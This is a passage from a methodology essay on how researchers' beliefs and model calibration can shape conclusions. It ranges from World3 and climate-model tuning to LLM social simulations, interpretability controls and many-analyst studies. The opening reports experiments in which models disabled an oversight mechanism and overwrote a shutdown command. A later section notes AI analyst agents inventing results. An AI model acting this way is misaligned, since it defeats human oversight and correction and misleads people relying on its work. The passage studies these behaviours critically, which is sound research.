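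Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and descriptions that assume the model has humanlike motives. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them come across information showing that the developers wanted something different and that the models could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it, but a model with no goals of its own might do the same by following a forceful instruction literally.

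Researchers who run such tests can reasonably answer that a real user might give the same instruction, and that disabling oversight is dangerous whatever the reason. This is a good defence of the claim that models will sometimes take harmful actions, but not of the claim that they have secret aims. Prompting also can't easily explain every result. In another study, models working through a series of maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. A model that simply obeyed its latest instruction would not do that, though one that prioritised finishing the problems might.

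Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the methods used up to mid-2025 could not support strong claims that models scheme or that they don't. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or unimportant. They point out that flawed rewards are known to produce unwanted behaviour, and that models' training text is full of human plots and deceptions.

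## Social simulations that are fitted to known facts

Researchers who simulate a whole society write equations or rules for how its parts affect one another, so the behaviour they observe follows from their own rules, whereas Nim's trainers could at least check their impressions against recordings of a real animal. The researchers then adjust the unknown numbers in the rules until the simulation reproduces known history, a step known as *calibration* or tuning. Many call the simulation "validated" once it matches, and cite the match as a reason to trust its results about the future or about an untried policy.

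Suppose a country's population has grown by 2% a year. One team assumes that births add 4% a year and deaths remove 2%, while another assumes 3% and 1%. Both simulations reproduce the past population exactly. But if births fell by half, the first simulated population would stop growing, while the second would grow by 0.5% a year and be 65% larger after a century. A longer record of the total population wouldn't show which team is right, though a register of births would.

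Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made this argument about computer models of the earth in a 1994 article, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out, as too many births and too many deaths would in the first team's simulation. Natural systems are also open to outside influences that no model fully includes, so a model that has matched past data may fail when conditions change. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that a match can support a model to some degree but can never prove it true, and that calling a model "validated" therefore claims too much.

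### World3 and its critics

The best-known simulation of this kind is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with the world's long-term problems. World3 treats the world as a single region and covers the years from 1900 to 2100. It tracks *stocks*, such as people, factories, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution, and the *flows* that raise or lower them, such as births, investment and mining. Factories produce goods, and part of that output is used to build more factories, so growth leads to more growth. More factories also use up resources faster and cause more pollution.

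The designers drew many of these relationships as curves, using partial data and their own judgement. One curve sets the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources. The share is 10% when half of the original resources remain, 50% when 30% remain, and 70% when 20% remain. Industry therefore runs short of investment long before the resources are gone.

The "standard run" roughly follows history from 1900 to 1970 and assumes no major change in policy afterwards. Industrial output and food per person peak early in the twenty-first century and then collapse, and population falls decades later. When the designers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. They also tried pollution controls, higher farm yields and better birth control, but growth still ended in decline before 2100. The simulated world stayed stable only if people deliberately stopped the growth of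 both population and industry.

In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex responded to *The Limits to Growth* with *Models of Doom*, edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. Their main criticism was that the model's assumptions had produced the collapse. In the model, population and industry could grow by a percentage every year, but resources, farmland and pollution control could not.

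A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. The standard run assumed enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a rate g, a supply that would last S years at today's rate will last

ln(1 + gS) / g years

If resource use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the current rate lasts 60 years, and doubling it adds only 16 more. But if output grows by 4% a year while technology cuts the resources needed for each unit of output by 5% a year, resource use shrinks by 1% a year. All future use then adds up to 100 years' worth at the current rate, so the resources never run out.

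The Sussex group made a similar change in the model itself, letting resource supplies and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, and the simulated world no longer collapsed. The designers had varied the amounts of resources and pollution, but nearly all their runs combined percentage growth with limits that could not grow that way. Such runs were likely to end in collapse whether or not the real world would, so their agreement was almost no evidence of a real collapse (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

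Meadows and colleagues replied that steady improvement at no cost is also an assumption, and a less cautious one. New technology requires capital, takes decades to spread and has side effects. They also said that World3 was meant to show a general tendency to grow past a limit and then fall back, not to forecast dates. This is a fair defence of their caution, but in making it they concede that the result depends on a belief about technology. The two sides disagree about whether technology can keep reducing resource use and pollution faster than output grows, and neither side's simulation could settle that.

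Later data provide a better test than the history of 1900 to 1970, because the designers could not have adjusted the model to fit them. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted better than a run with many technological improvements or one in which society chose stability. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a later version of World3. This time two scenarios fitted best: one with twice the original resources, which ended in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technological progress and a much milder decline.

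These comparisons suggest that World3 described the growth of the late twentieth century reasonably well. But the two scenarios had hardly separated by 2020, so the data are about equally probable under both and can't show whether a collapse is coming. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's settings to fit recent data more closely, and the new version still predicted a collapse. The closer fit is more reason to expect that collapse only if facts used to adjust a model can also count as evidence for it.

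### Using the same facts twice

The philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that a fact supports a theory especially well if nobody used it to build the theory, even if scientists had known the fact for years. Such a fact is called use-novel. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. In 1915 Einstein's theory of general relativity gave the right figure, and Einstein had not adjusted any number in the theory to produce it.

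John Worrall developed this view. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) quotes a passage according to which facts used to build a specific theory within an accepted framework support that theory, but not the framework. On this view, the history of 1900 to 1970 could favour one investment rate in World3 over another, but could not support the idea that growth runs into fixed limits. Many climate scientists similarly hold that agreement with the data used for tuning should not increase confidence in a model.

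Steele and Werndl reject this as a general rule. They use Bayes' theorem, in which a model's support depends on how probable it made the facts before anyone adjusted it. If the model has several possible settings, that probability is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each setting was beforehand:

P(facts, given the model) = Σ P(facts, given the setting) × P(setting, given the model)

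Suppose a model has ten equally likely settings. One gives the known facts a probability of 1 and the other nine give them 0, so the model as a whole gives them 0.1. A rival model with no adjustable settings gives them 0.5. The facts therefore favour the rival by 5 to 1, even though the first model fits better once adjusted. Comparing only the adjusted version with the rival would wrongly favour the first model by 2 to 1, because it ignores the nine settings that failed.

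The same facts would favour the adjustable model by 5 to 1 if the rival had given them a probability of only 0.02. The result would also change if the designers had good reasons to prefer the successful setting from the start. For example, if laboratory measurements had already given that setting a probability of 0.6, the adjustable model would have given the facts a probability of 0.6, slightly higher than the first rival's.

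Steele and Werndl give a real example, a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann that compared two families of climate models. One family included both natural and human influences on temperature, and the other included only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to adjust two uncertain numbers, the cooling effect of particles in the air and the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, so the temperature record both helped to choose the settings and supported the family with natural influences over the other. Steele and Werndl also discuss another pair of models, where the same range of settings fitted the record in both, so the record gave no reason to prefer either model.

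The calculation is no more reliable than its list of settings. Designers who know the history they want to reproduce may discard equations as well as numbers, and nobody records how many they tried. By then, the facts have already raised their confidence in the equations they kept. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich guest because of an earring found at the scene, and who can't then count the earring as further evidence against her. They also distinguish support for one model over another from support for a model against every alternative. The second is much harder to calculate because nobody can list all the alternatives.

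Testing a model against facts that nobody knew when it was built avoids the problem of uncounted choices. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, sets out conditions under which successful predictions support a model more than facts it was adjusted to fit. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl call the usual rule against using the same facts to adjust and test a model too crude. Their view seems right as a matter of logic, but the rule is still a sensible precaution for a model like World3, because nobody can say how many other curves its designers might have drawn.

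### When several models agree

If a model's result might depend on an arbitrary assumption, researchers can build other models with different assumptions. The ecologist Richard Levins defended this approach in a 1966 article, *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The lies are the models, each of which is false in some way because it simplifies. If several models simplify in different ways and still lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

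Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models may share a false assumption. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, any result that follows from all of them would also be true. But usually we know that all of them are false in some respect, and their agreement may come from a shared error. Levins answered that biologists can also test the shared assumptions against nature. This is reasonable, but it means that part of the evidence has to come from outside the models.

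Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical standard in a 2018 article, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. A further model or experiment adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the irregular movement of tiny particles in water. Robert Brown first saw it in particles from pollen, and one explanation was that they were alive. Brown then tried particles of glass and rock, which also moved, so life could not be the cause. Repeating the observation with more pollen would not have tested that explanation.

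World3 grew out of Jay Forrester's earlier model, World2, which also tended towards collapse. Its agreement with World2 adds little by Schupbach's standard, because both combine percentage growth with fixed limits and neither can show what happens without those limits. A group of Latin American researchers published a more informative comparison, the Bariloche model, in 1976. They did not treat exhaustible resources as a limit, and they asked whether the world could meet everyone's basic needs. In their model, it largely could. They were no more neutral than the designers of World3, and their result doesn't show that resources are plentiful. But it makes it harder to claim that any reasonable model of the world economy would collapse.

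### People played by language models

World3 models only totals, not individual people. An *agent-based model* simulates individuals, called agents, who follow rules and react to one another. In the most famous one, from 1971, Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become sharply segregated even if each household only mildly prefers neighbours like itself. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that such models can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that it is the actual cause. Critics of Schelling's model point out that it omits racist institutions and discriminatory lending, which also produce segregated cities.

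Since 2023, many researchers have replaced the simple rules with language models. They give each agent a description of a person, a memory and sometimes the ability to plan, and the language model generates what the agent says and does. The designers' beliefs can still enter through the descriptions and instructions they write. The language model was also trained on texts that contain many people's beliefs about how others behave, including published social science.

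Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 such studies checked their simulations. Fifteen used only subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable, and another seven relied mainly on such checks. About half of the 35 included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which is more than older agent-based models usually offered. One study compared simulated Reddit users with real ones and found that the agents went along with the group more than people did. A general impression of realism probably would not have revealed this difference.

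Even objective checks often tested the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share, researchers have to test whether agents react to what they see as people do, not just whether the agents' posts read like real ones. One person classified all the studies, so another reader might have counted a few differently.

Most of the studies also ran their simulation only once, partly because of cost, although a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Larooij and Törnberg describe a small simulation with 100 agents and 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to the model and would have cost $5 with a cheap model in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would have cost $5,000. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), a single 15-step run with 19,235 agents took about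 275,000 calls, even though the researchers grouped similar agents together.

### When the model has read the result

Some researchers judge a simulation by whether it reproduces a well-known social pattern, such as people forming groups with similar opinions. When the agents are language models, their training data probably describes that pattern. The agents might reproduce it because they interact as people do, or because they have learned what usually happens in such studies. The pattern is likely either way, so it provides little evidence that the agents behave like people.

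Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make this objection to an experiment with the naming game, in which two players each choose a name and succeed if the names match. Pairs of language models gradually settled on shared names, and the researchers saw this as the spontaneous formation of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg found that the models recognise the structure of the game despite the original experiment's precautions, and argue that the models simply reproduce conventions from their training text.

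Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, accept in a reply that training text can distort some studies of this kind, but deny that it makes genuinely new group behaviour impossible to study. Recognising a game doesn't determine which name the group will choose, so that choice may still depend on how the players interact. But the players' agreement on any name at all is weak evidence of such behaviour, because a model that has learned the game has also learned that players are supposed to coordinate.

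### Agents built from interviews

A stronger check is to simulate particular people and compare each agent with the person it represents. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks, to show how consistent their own answers were.

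The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, different information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, and never gave the model the answer it had to predict. The table shows how often each method predicted the survey answers that people gave soon after the interview.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
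|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts (such as age, sex and race) | 60.4% |
| Agent with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Agents given demographic facts did barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone, but agents given interviews did clearly better. The test could easily have come out otherwise, so this is good evidence that the agents captured something about individuals.

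An earlier version of the study reported that interview-based agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated them, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's AI strategy, still cites that figure. The equivalent figure in the current version is 87%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the same measure, so it is more informative to measure the agents' improvement over that baseline. Agents based on interviews closed half of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, and agents based on both interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds of it.

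The agents did much worse in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents' choices differed from people's by an average of 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues found that the agents chose the highest-earning option more often than people did.

The agents' attitudes were also more strongly correlated with political ideology than the real participants' attitudes were. The average correlation was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.38 among the best-informed agents and 0.57 among agents given only demographic facts. A researcher who believes that politics shapes nearly all of people's opinions would find more support for this among the agents than among the people they represent.

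The experiments showed a similar exaggeration. The best-informed agents correctly distinguished larger effects from smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five studies, but typically overstated their size by a factor of 4.9. Because the number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, a researcher who planned a real experiment from an effect overstated that much would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

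These agents answered questions separately and never interacted, so Larooij and Törnberg left the earlier version of the study out of their review. Two simulated people who each answer a survey accurately might still argue with, copy or trust each other in unrealistic ways. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) comes a little closer to interaction by testing whether a model can predict how a particular user would respond to something they see on social media. But in a simulated society, each response also changes what other agents see, and small errors can build up.

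### How the analyst's settings change the result

Researchers who use language models as survey respondents also have to choose a model, how much to tell it about each person, and how to ask the questions. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much these choices matter. The real data came from 85 people who answered questions about whether people generally get what they deserve and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26.

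Cummins simulated the same people in 252 defensible ways, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version gave 0.24, which was almost exactly right. Raising that version's *temperature* (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18. A researcher with almost any expectation about the result could have found a version that agreed with it.

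Some of this spread is due to chance, because the sample had only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole range, because the 95% confidence interval for the real correlation, 0.05 to 0.45, was much narrower than the spread of the simulations.

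Choosing the version that best fits some real data may not solve the problem. Cummins did this with half of the people, and the chosen version missed their correlation by only 0.003 but missed the other half's by 0.381. As with the adjustable model in the earlier example, but on a larger scale, there were so many versions that at least one was likely to fit well by luck.

Cummins also repeated part of a well-known study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in which a language model predicted one of a voter's survey answers from the others. They tested whether the predictions reproduced the pattern of associations among the answers. Their own data gave a match of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Among 53 versions that produced usable results, the match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the original conclusion was possible but far from guaranteed.

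Choosing the best version worked much better here, perhaps because this study had 500 people instead of 85. The chosen version scored 0.877 on the half of the data used to choose it and 0.804 on the other half. So calibration can find a version that works, if there is enough data and researchers test that version on people whose data weren't used to choose it. But a version that works for one question may fail for another. The model and settings that did best on the voter data beat only about a quarter of the versions on the earlier task. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check for this kind of dependence before they draw conclusions from simulated societies.

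### Situations that nobody has observed

Simulations would be most useful for questions that researchers can't answer from existing data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared language models' predictions with human predictions in new scenarios. That study, by Hewitt and colleagues, gives some reason for optimism. According to Cummins's summary, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the results of 70 survey experiments and were at least as accurate as human forecasters', though they tended to overstate the effects. But individuals answered questions in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a model can simulate a society in which people influence one another over months.

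Designers can at least avoid telling agents what to do. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) studies how personality affects political division in simulated networks. Its open-ended instructions don't presuppose an outcome or tell the agents that they are in an experiment. One version of the simulation also matches the agents to statistics about real people. These precautions make the prompts less likely to produce the division the researchers are looking for. But they can't remove what the language model learned about political division during training, and matching the agents' personalities to real ones doesn't show that the agents will argue as real people do.

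SocioVerse2 lets researchers run the same simulated society with and without a policy and compare the results. Its designers checked it against census trends, official statistics and records of public opinion, but they acknowledge that none of these data fully cover the hypothetical situations that such simulations are mainly for. The difference between the two runs shows what the policy does under the model's assumptions, and the designers say that any claim about its effect on real people needs evidence from outside the simulation. Two simulations could match all of these data and still disagree about the policy, as the two population models did about a fall in births.

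## Tests that allow a model to contradict its designers

Designers can also test their own procedure by simulating data in which their belief is false and counting how often the procedure supports the belief anyway. If they do the same with data in which the belief is true, the two rates give a direct estimate of the likelihood ratio.

The team studying school dropout could write a program that generates imaginary pupils, whose poverty, illness, grades and distance to school correlate much as they do in real records. In 200 of the simulated datasets, poverty is the main cause of dropout. In another 200 it has no effect, and pupils leave because of illness or a long journey. A colleague mixes up the datasets, and the team runs its whole procedure on each one without knowing which kind it is. Suppose the team names poverty as the main cause in 184 of the 200 datasets where it is, and in 130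 of the 200 where it isn't. Then

likelihood ratio = (184/200) / (130/200) = 0.92/0.65 ≈ 1.4

If the team starts with a probability of 0.5, the real analysis's agreement with the team should raise that to 0.59. Simulating more datasets would barely change this, because 200 of each kind already place the ratio between about 1.3 and 1.6. If the real analysis had failed to name poverty, the ratio would have been 0.08/0.35, or 0.23, and the probability would have fallen to 0.19.

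The simulated procedure has to include the choice of features. Suppose that when poverty has no effect, each list of features has a 10% chance of showing one by luck. If the lists' results are independent, a team that tries ten lists and reports one that agrees with its belief will find such a list in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of datasets, or 130 of 200. If the team simulated only its final model, with its features fixed, it would count about 20 false confirmations and greatly overrate its test.

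AI agents can make all these choices afresh 400 times, which people can hardly do. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposite beliefs about disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models to the same survey data over ten rounds, then chose one to report. On average, agents with pro-immigration beliefs reported effects 0.020 higher than agents with anti-immigration beliefs. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which the agents' beliefs must have produced through the choices they made. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 400 would cost less than $700.

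Shuffling is easy, but it breaks every link with the outcome at once. If the dropout team shuffled its records of who left school, neither poverty nor illness would predict dropout, and even the closed model would usually show no link. To catch that model's error, the team has to simulate records in which illness is the real cause.

It can do so only for rival causes it has thought of, so if nobody on the team suspects bullying, none of the 200 false worlds will contain it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of simulated world can matter in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested four versions of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers also use to separate a language model's internal activity into features. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features and checked how many each version recovered. One version recovered 99.9% of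 them when all the features were equally common, but only 43% when some were much more common than others, as happens in real language models. Researchers who had simulated only equally common features would have thought the problem solved. Asking a critic to design the false worlds would help, though critics also overlook things.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a simpler way to create a case where the belief is false. They replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and check whether their method still produces a plausible explanation of what the network has learned.

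The idea resembles a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this check to *probes*, simple models that try to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from that activity whether a film review is positive, researchers may conclude that the network has learned to recognise sentiment. The paper compares the trained network with B randomised copies and calculates

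p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p can be as low as 0.01, which would mean that no random copy did as well as the trained network.

The paper tried this on three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that represent each word before the network processes it already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The belief that this network builds up a representation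 of geography therefore passed a test it could have failed, although most of the information was already in the initial word representations.

A network that fails the test may still contain the information. Many words are nearly always nouns, so a probe can often identify a noun from the word alone, even after the word has passed through random layers. Comparing a probe with random guessing therefore attributes to the network information that was already in its input. Comparing it with probes on random copies of the network corrects for this.

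*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on sparse autoencoders, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature would be active. In many settings, features from randomised networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the network noise instead of words, so they probably reflected patterns in the text, which a random network can preserve.

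Features in the later layers of the trained networks did respond to a wider range of words than features in the random networks, which mostly responded to one word or a few. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a feature, but a feature that responds to the same idea in many different words is harder to explain without learning.

The control can also randomise part of the autoencoder instead of the network it examines. Korznikov and colleagues held some of the autoencoder's parts at or near random values and trained the rest. These versions scored up to 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's answers as intended, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the fully trained version. Like the comparison of candidate genes for depression with other genes, these controls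 show how well an arbitrary choice would have done.

### Running every defensible analysis

A team can also vary its own choices to check whether its result depends on any of them. It lists the reasonable ways to measure each quantity, select cases and build the model, then runs every combination and looks at the whole range of results. This is called *multiverse analysis* or *specification-curve analysis*. In a *many-analyst* study, the different choices come from independent teams.

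In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted analysis plans before running their models but could change the plans later. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had a reason to look for a striking result.

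The 71 teams with numerical results produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half could not be distinguished from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew more than one conclusion, and of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. The researchers recorded 107 common decisions and characteristics of the teams, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. Neither the teams' expertise nor their attitudes towards immigration were significantly related to their results.

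Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same experiment and reached a different conclusion about the researchers' attitudes. Before seeing the data, the researchers in the experiment had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. After adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found that estimates from pro-immigration teams averaged 0.085 higher than those from anti-immigration teams, which is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Combinations of five design choices accounted for 68% of the gap. One of these choices was whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants in a country or as the yearly change.

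Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed this because it put teams' views and their design choices into the same regression. If views affect results by influencing the choices, then holding the choices fixed hides the effect. This is sound, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because the 2022 study also found no significant correlation when it compared teams' views directly with their average results. Without adjustments, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033. It became large and significant mainly when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline.

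Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object to how Borjas and Breznau made that adjustment. It compares teams within the same disciplinary category, so a team alone in its category has no comparison. Auspurg and Brüderl say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four such teams, all of which contradicted the claim of bias, and that the effect is no longer significant once those teams are included. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction. In an earlier version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas also note that their critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust, which suggests to them that the critics may be biased too.

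Both sides ran many specifications. Borjas and Breznau combined the choices from their own tables into 883 models and, using a lenient threshold, found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 showed no significant effect, and the other three were the original model and two close variants. So a set of specifications can reflect its designers' beliefs, just as a list of features can. The 883 models aren't 883 separate pieces of evidence, because they all use the same 71 teams and largely the same decisions about what to vary.

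The experiment shows that competent researchers with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. It is still uncertain whether their political views push them in a predictable direction, and the experiment may be too small to settle this, since only nine teams counted as anti-immigration.

#### Indefensible specifications

A critic can also object that a wide range of results means little if some of the analyses were bad. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the 73 teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six areas of policy, from pensions to housing. Immigration might affect support for one policy and not another. Engzell also doubts that observational data of this kind could answer a causal question. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they weren't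 looking for the best possible test. They wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable.

Counting specifications can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose illness causes absence from school and poverty has no effect. If the dropout team runs 100 specifications and only two include illness, the other 98 will point to poverty. The team could then report that its finding is 98% robust, even though only the two that include illness could have revealed the mistake.

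Removing bad analyses helps, but the rest can still disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them. In early trials, some agents invented their results, and others recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data. The analyses that passed still disagreed, sometimes even about the direction of an effect. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the analysts and had the lowest rejection rate. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have overlooked mistakes that it would make itself.

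Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to review 40 of their agents' analyses, with three reviewers for each. Most reviewers accepted 31 of the 40, but they agreed only weakly about which ones to reject. If experts can't agree on which analyses are defensible, nobody can sharply separate the defensible ones from the rest.

Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the *m-value*, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that pass review:

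m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low) and (share with a result at least as high)

They calculated the m-value for the human teams' results, using 4,392 analyses by AI agents as the comparison. If the human results had been typical of that set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. People may have selected striking results. They may also have used methods the agents rarely chose, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that did not appear in the agents' set. A result with a low m-value can still be correct, as in the example with 100 specifications, where the two correct analyses would have an m-value of 0.04.

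#### Assigning beliefs to analysts

Researchers can't randomly assign political views to people, but they can assign them to AI agents. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as they saw their results and decided what to try next. Two agents found much the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had caused it and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable on its own. The agents' final choice of which model to report widened the gap further.

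Bertran and colleagues found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. Telling them to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. The two studies' results may differ because Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which gave its belief many chances to influence the next step. Bertran and colleagues also fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, but this probably isn't the main reason, because Miao and colleagues still found gaps when they did the same.

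### Registering predictions in advance

In a *preregistered* study, researchers publish a dated statement of their hypothesis, measures and analysis before they see the outcome. The dropout team would have to name one list of features and say what result would count against its belief. If each list has a 10% chance of pointing to poverty by luck, the chance of a false confirmation drops from 65% to 10%.

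Registration can expose beliefs that would otherwise have survived, such as the Twitter auditors' expectation about readers' anger. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large publicly funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when trials had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Treatments and standards of care changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

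Registering a plan costs little money, but researchers have to make decisions before they know what problems the data will have. They can still depart from the plan if they say so, but many don't say so. Registration therefore works only if somebody compares the published report with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in a project called COMPare, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes or protocols and found that 58 had misreporting that called for a correction letter.

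A team can also register a plan and follow it exactly, yet leave no way for the model's results to contradict the team's beliefs. If the dropout team registers six measures of poverty and no measure of illness, registration does not make its belief any easier to contradict. Registration can't remove differences between plans either, as the immigration experiment showed.

### Blind analysis

Researchers sometimes need to look at the data before deciding how to analyse it. In a *blind analysis*, they work with the data while a colleague or a computer hides the result, for example by adding a secret number to it. They correct errors and settle their method, then reveal the result and report it whatever it is. A colleague could replace the names of the dropout team's features with letters, so that the team couldn't tell whether a change to the model made poverty look more or less important.

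This guards against checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low, and that later measurements rose gradually from it instead of going straight to the right value. He attributed this to physicists looking harder for mistakes when their number was much higher than Millikan's than when it was close to his. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a similar danger in psychology and machine learning, where researchers can choose how to transform or filter data after seeing how each choice affects the result, without realising that they are doing anything wrong.

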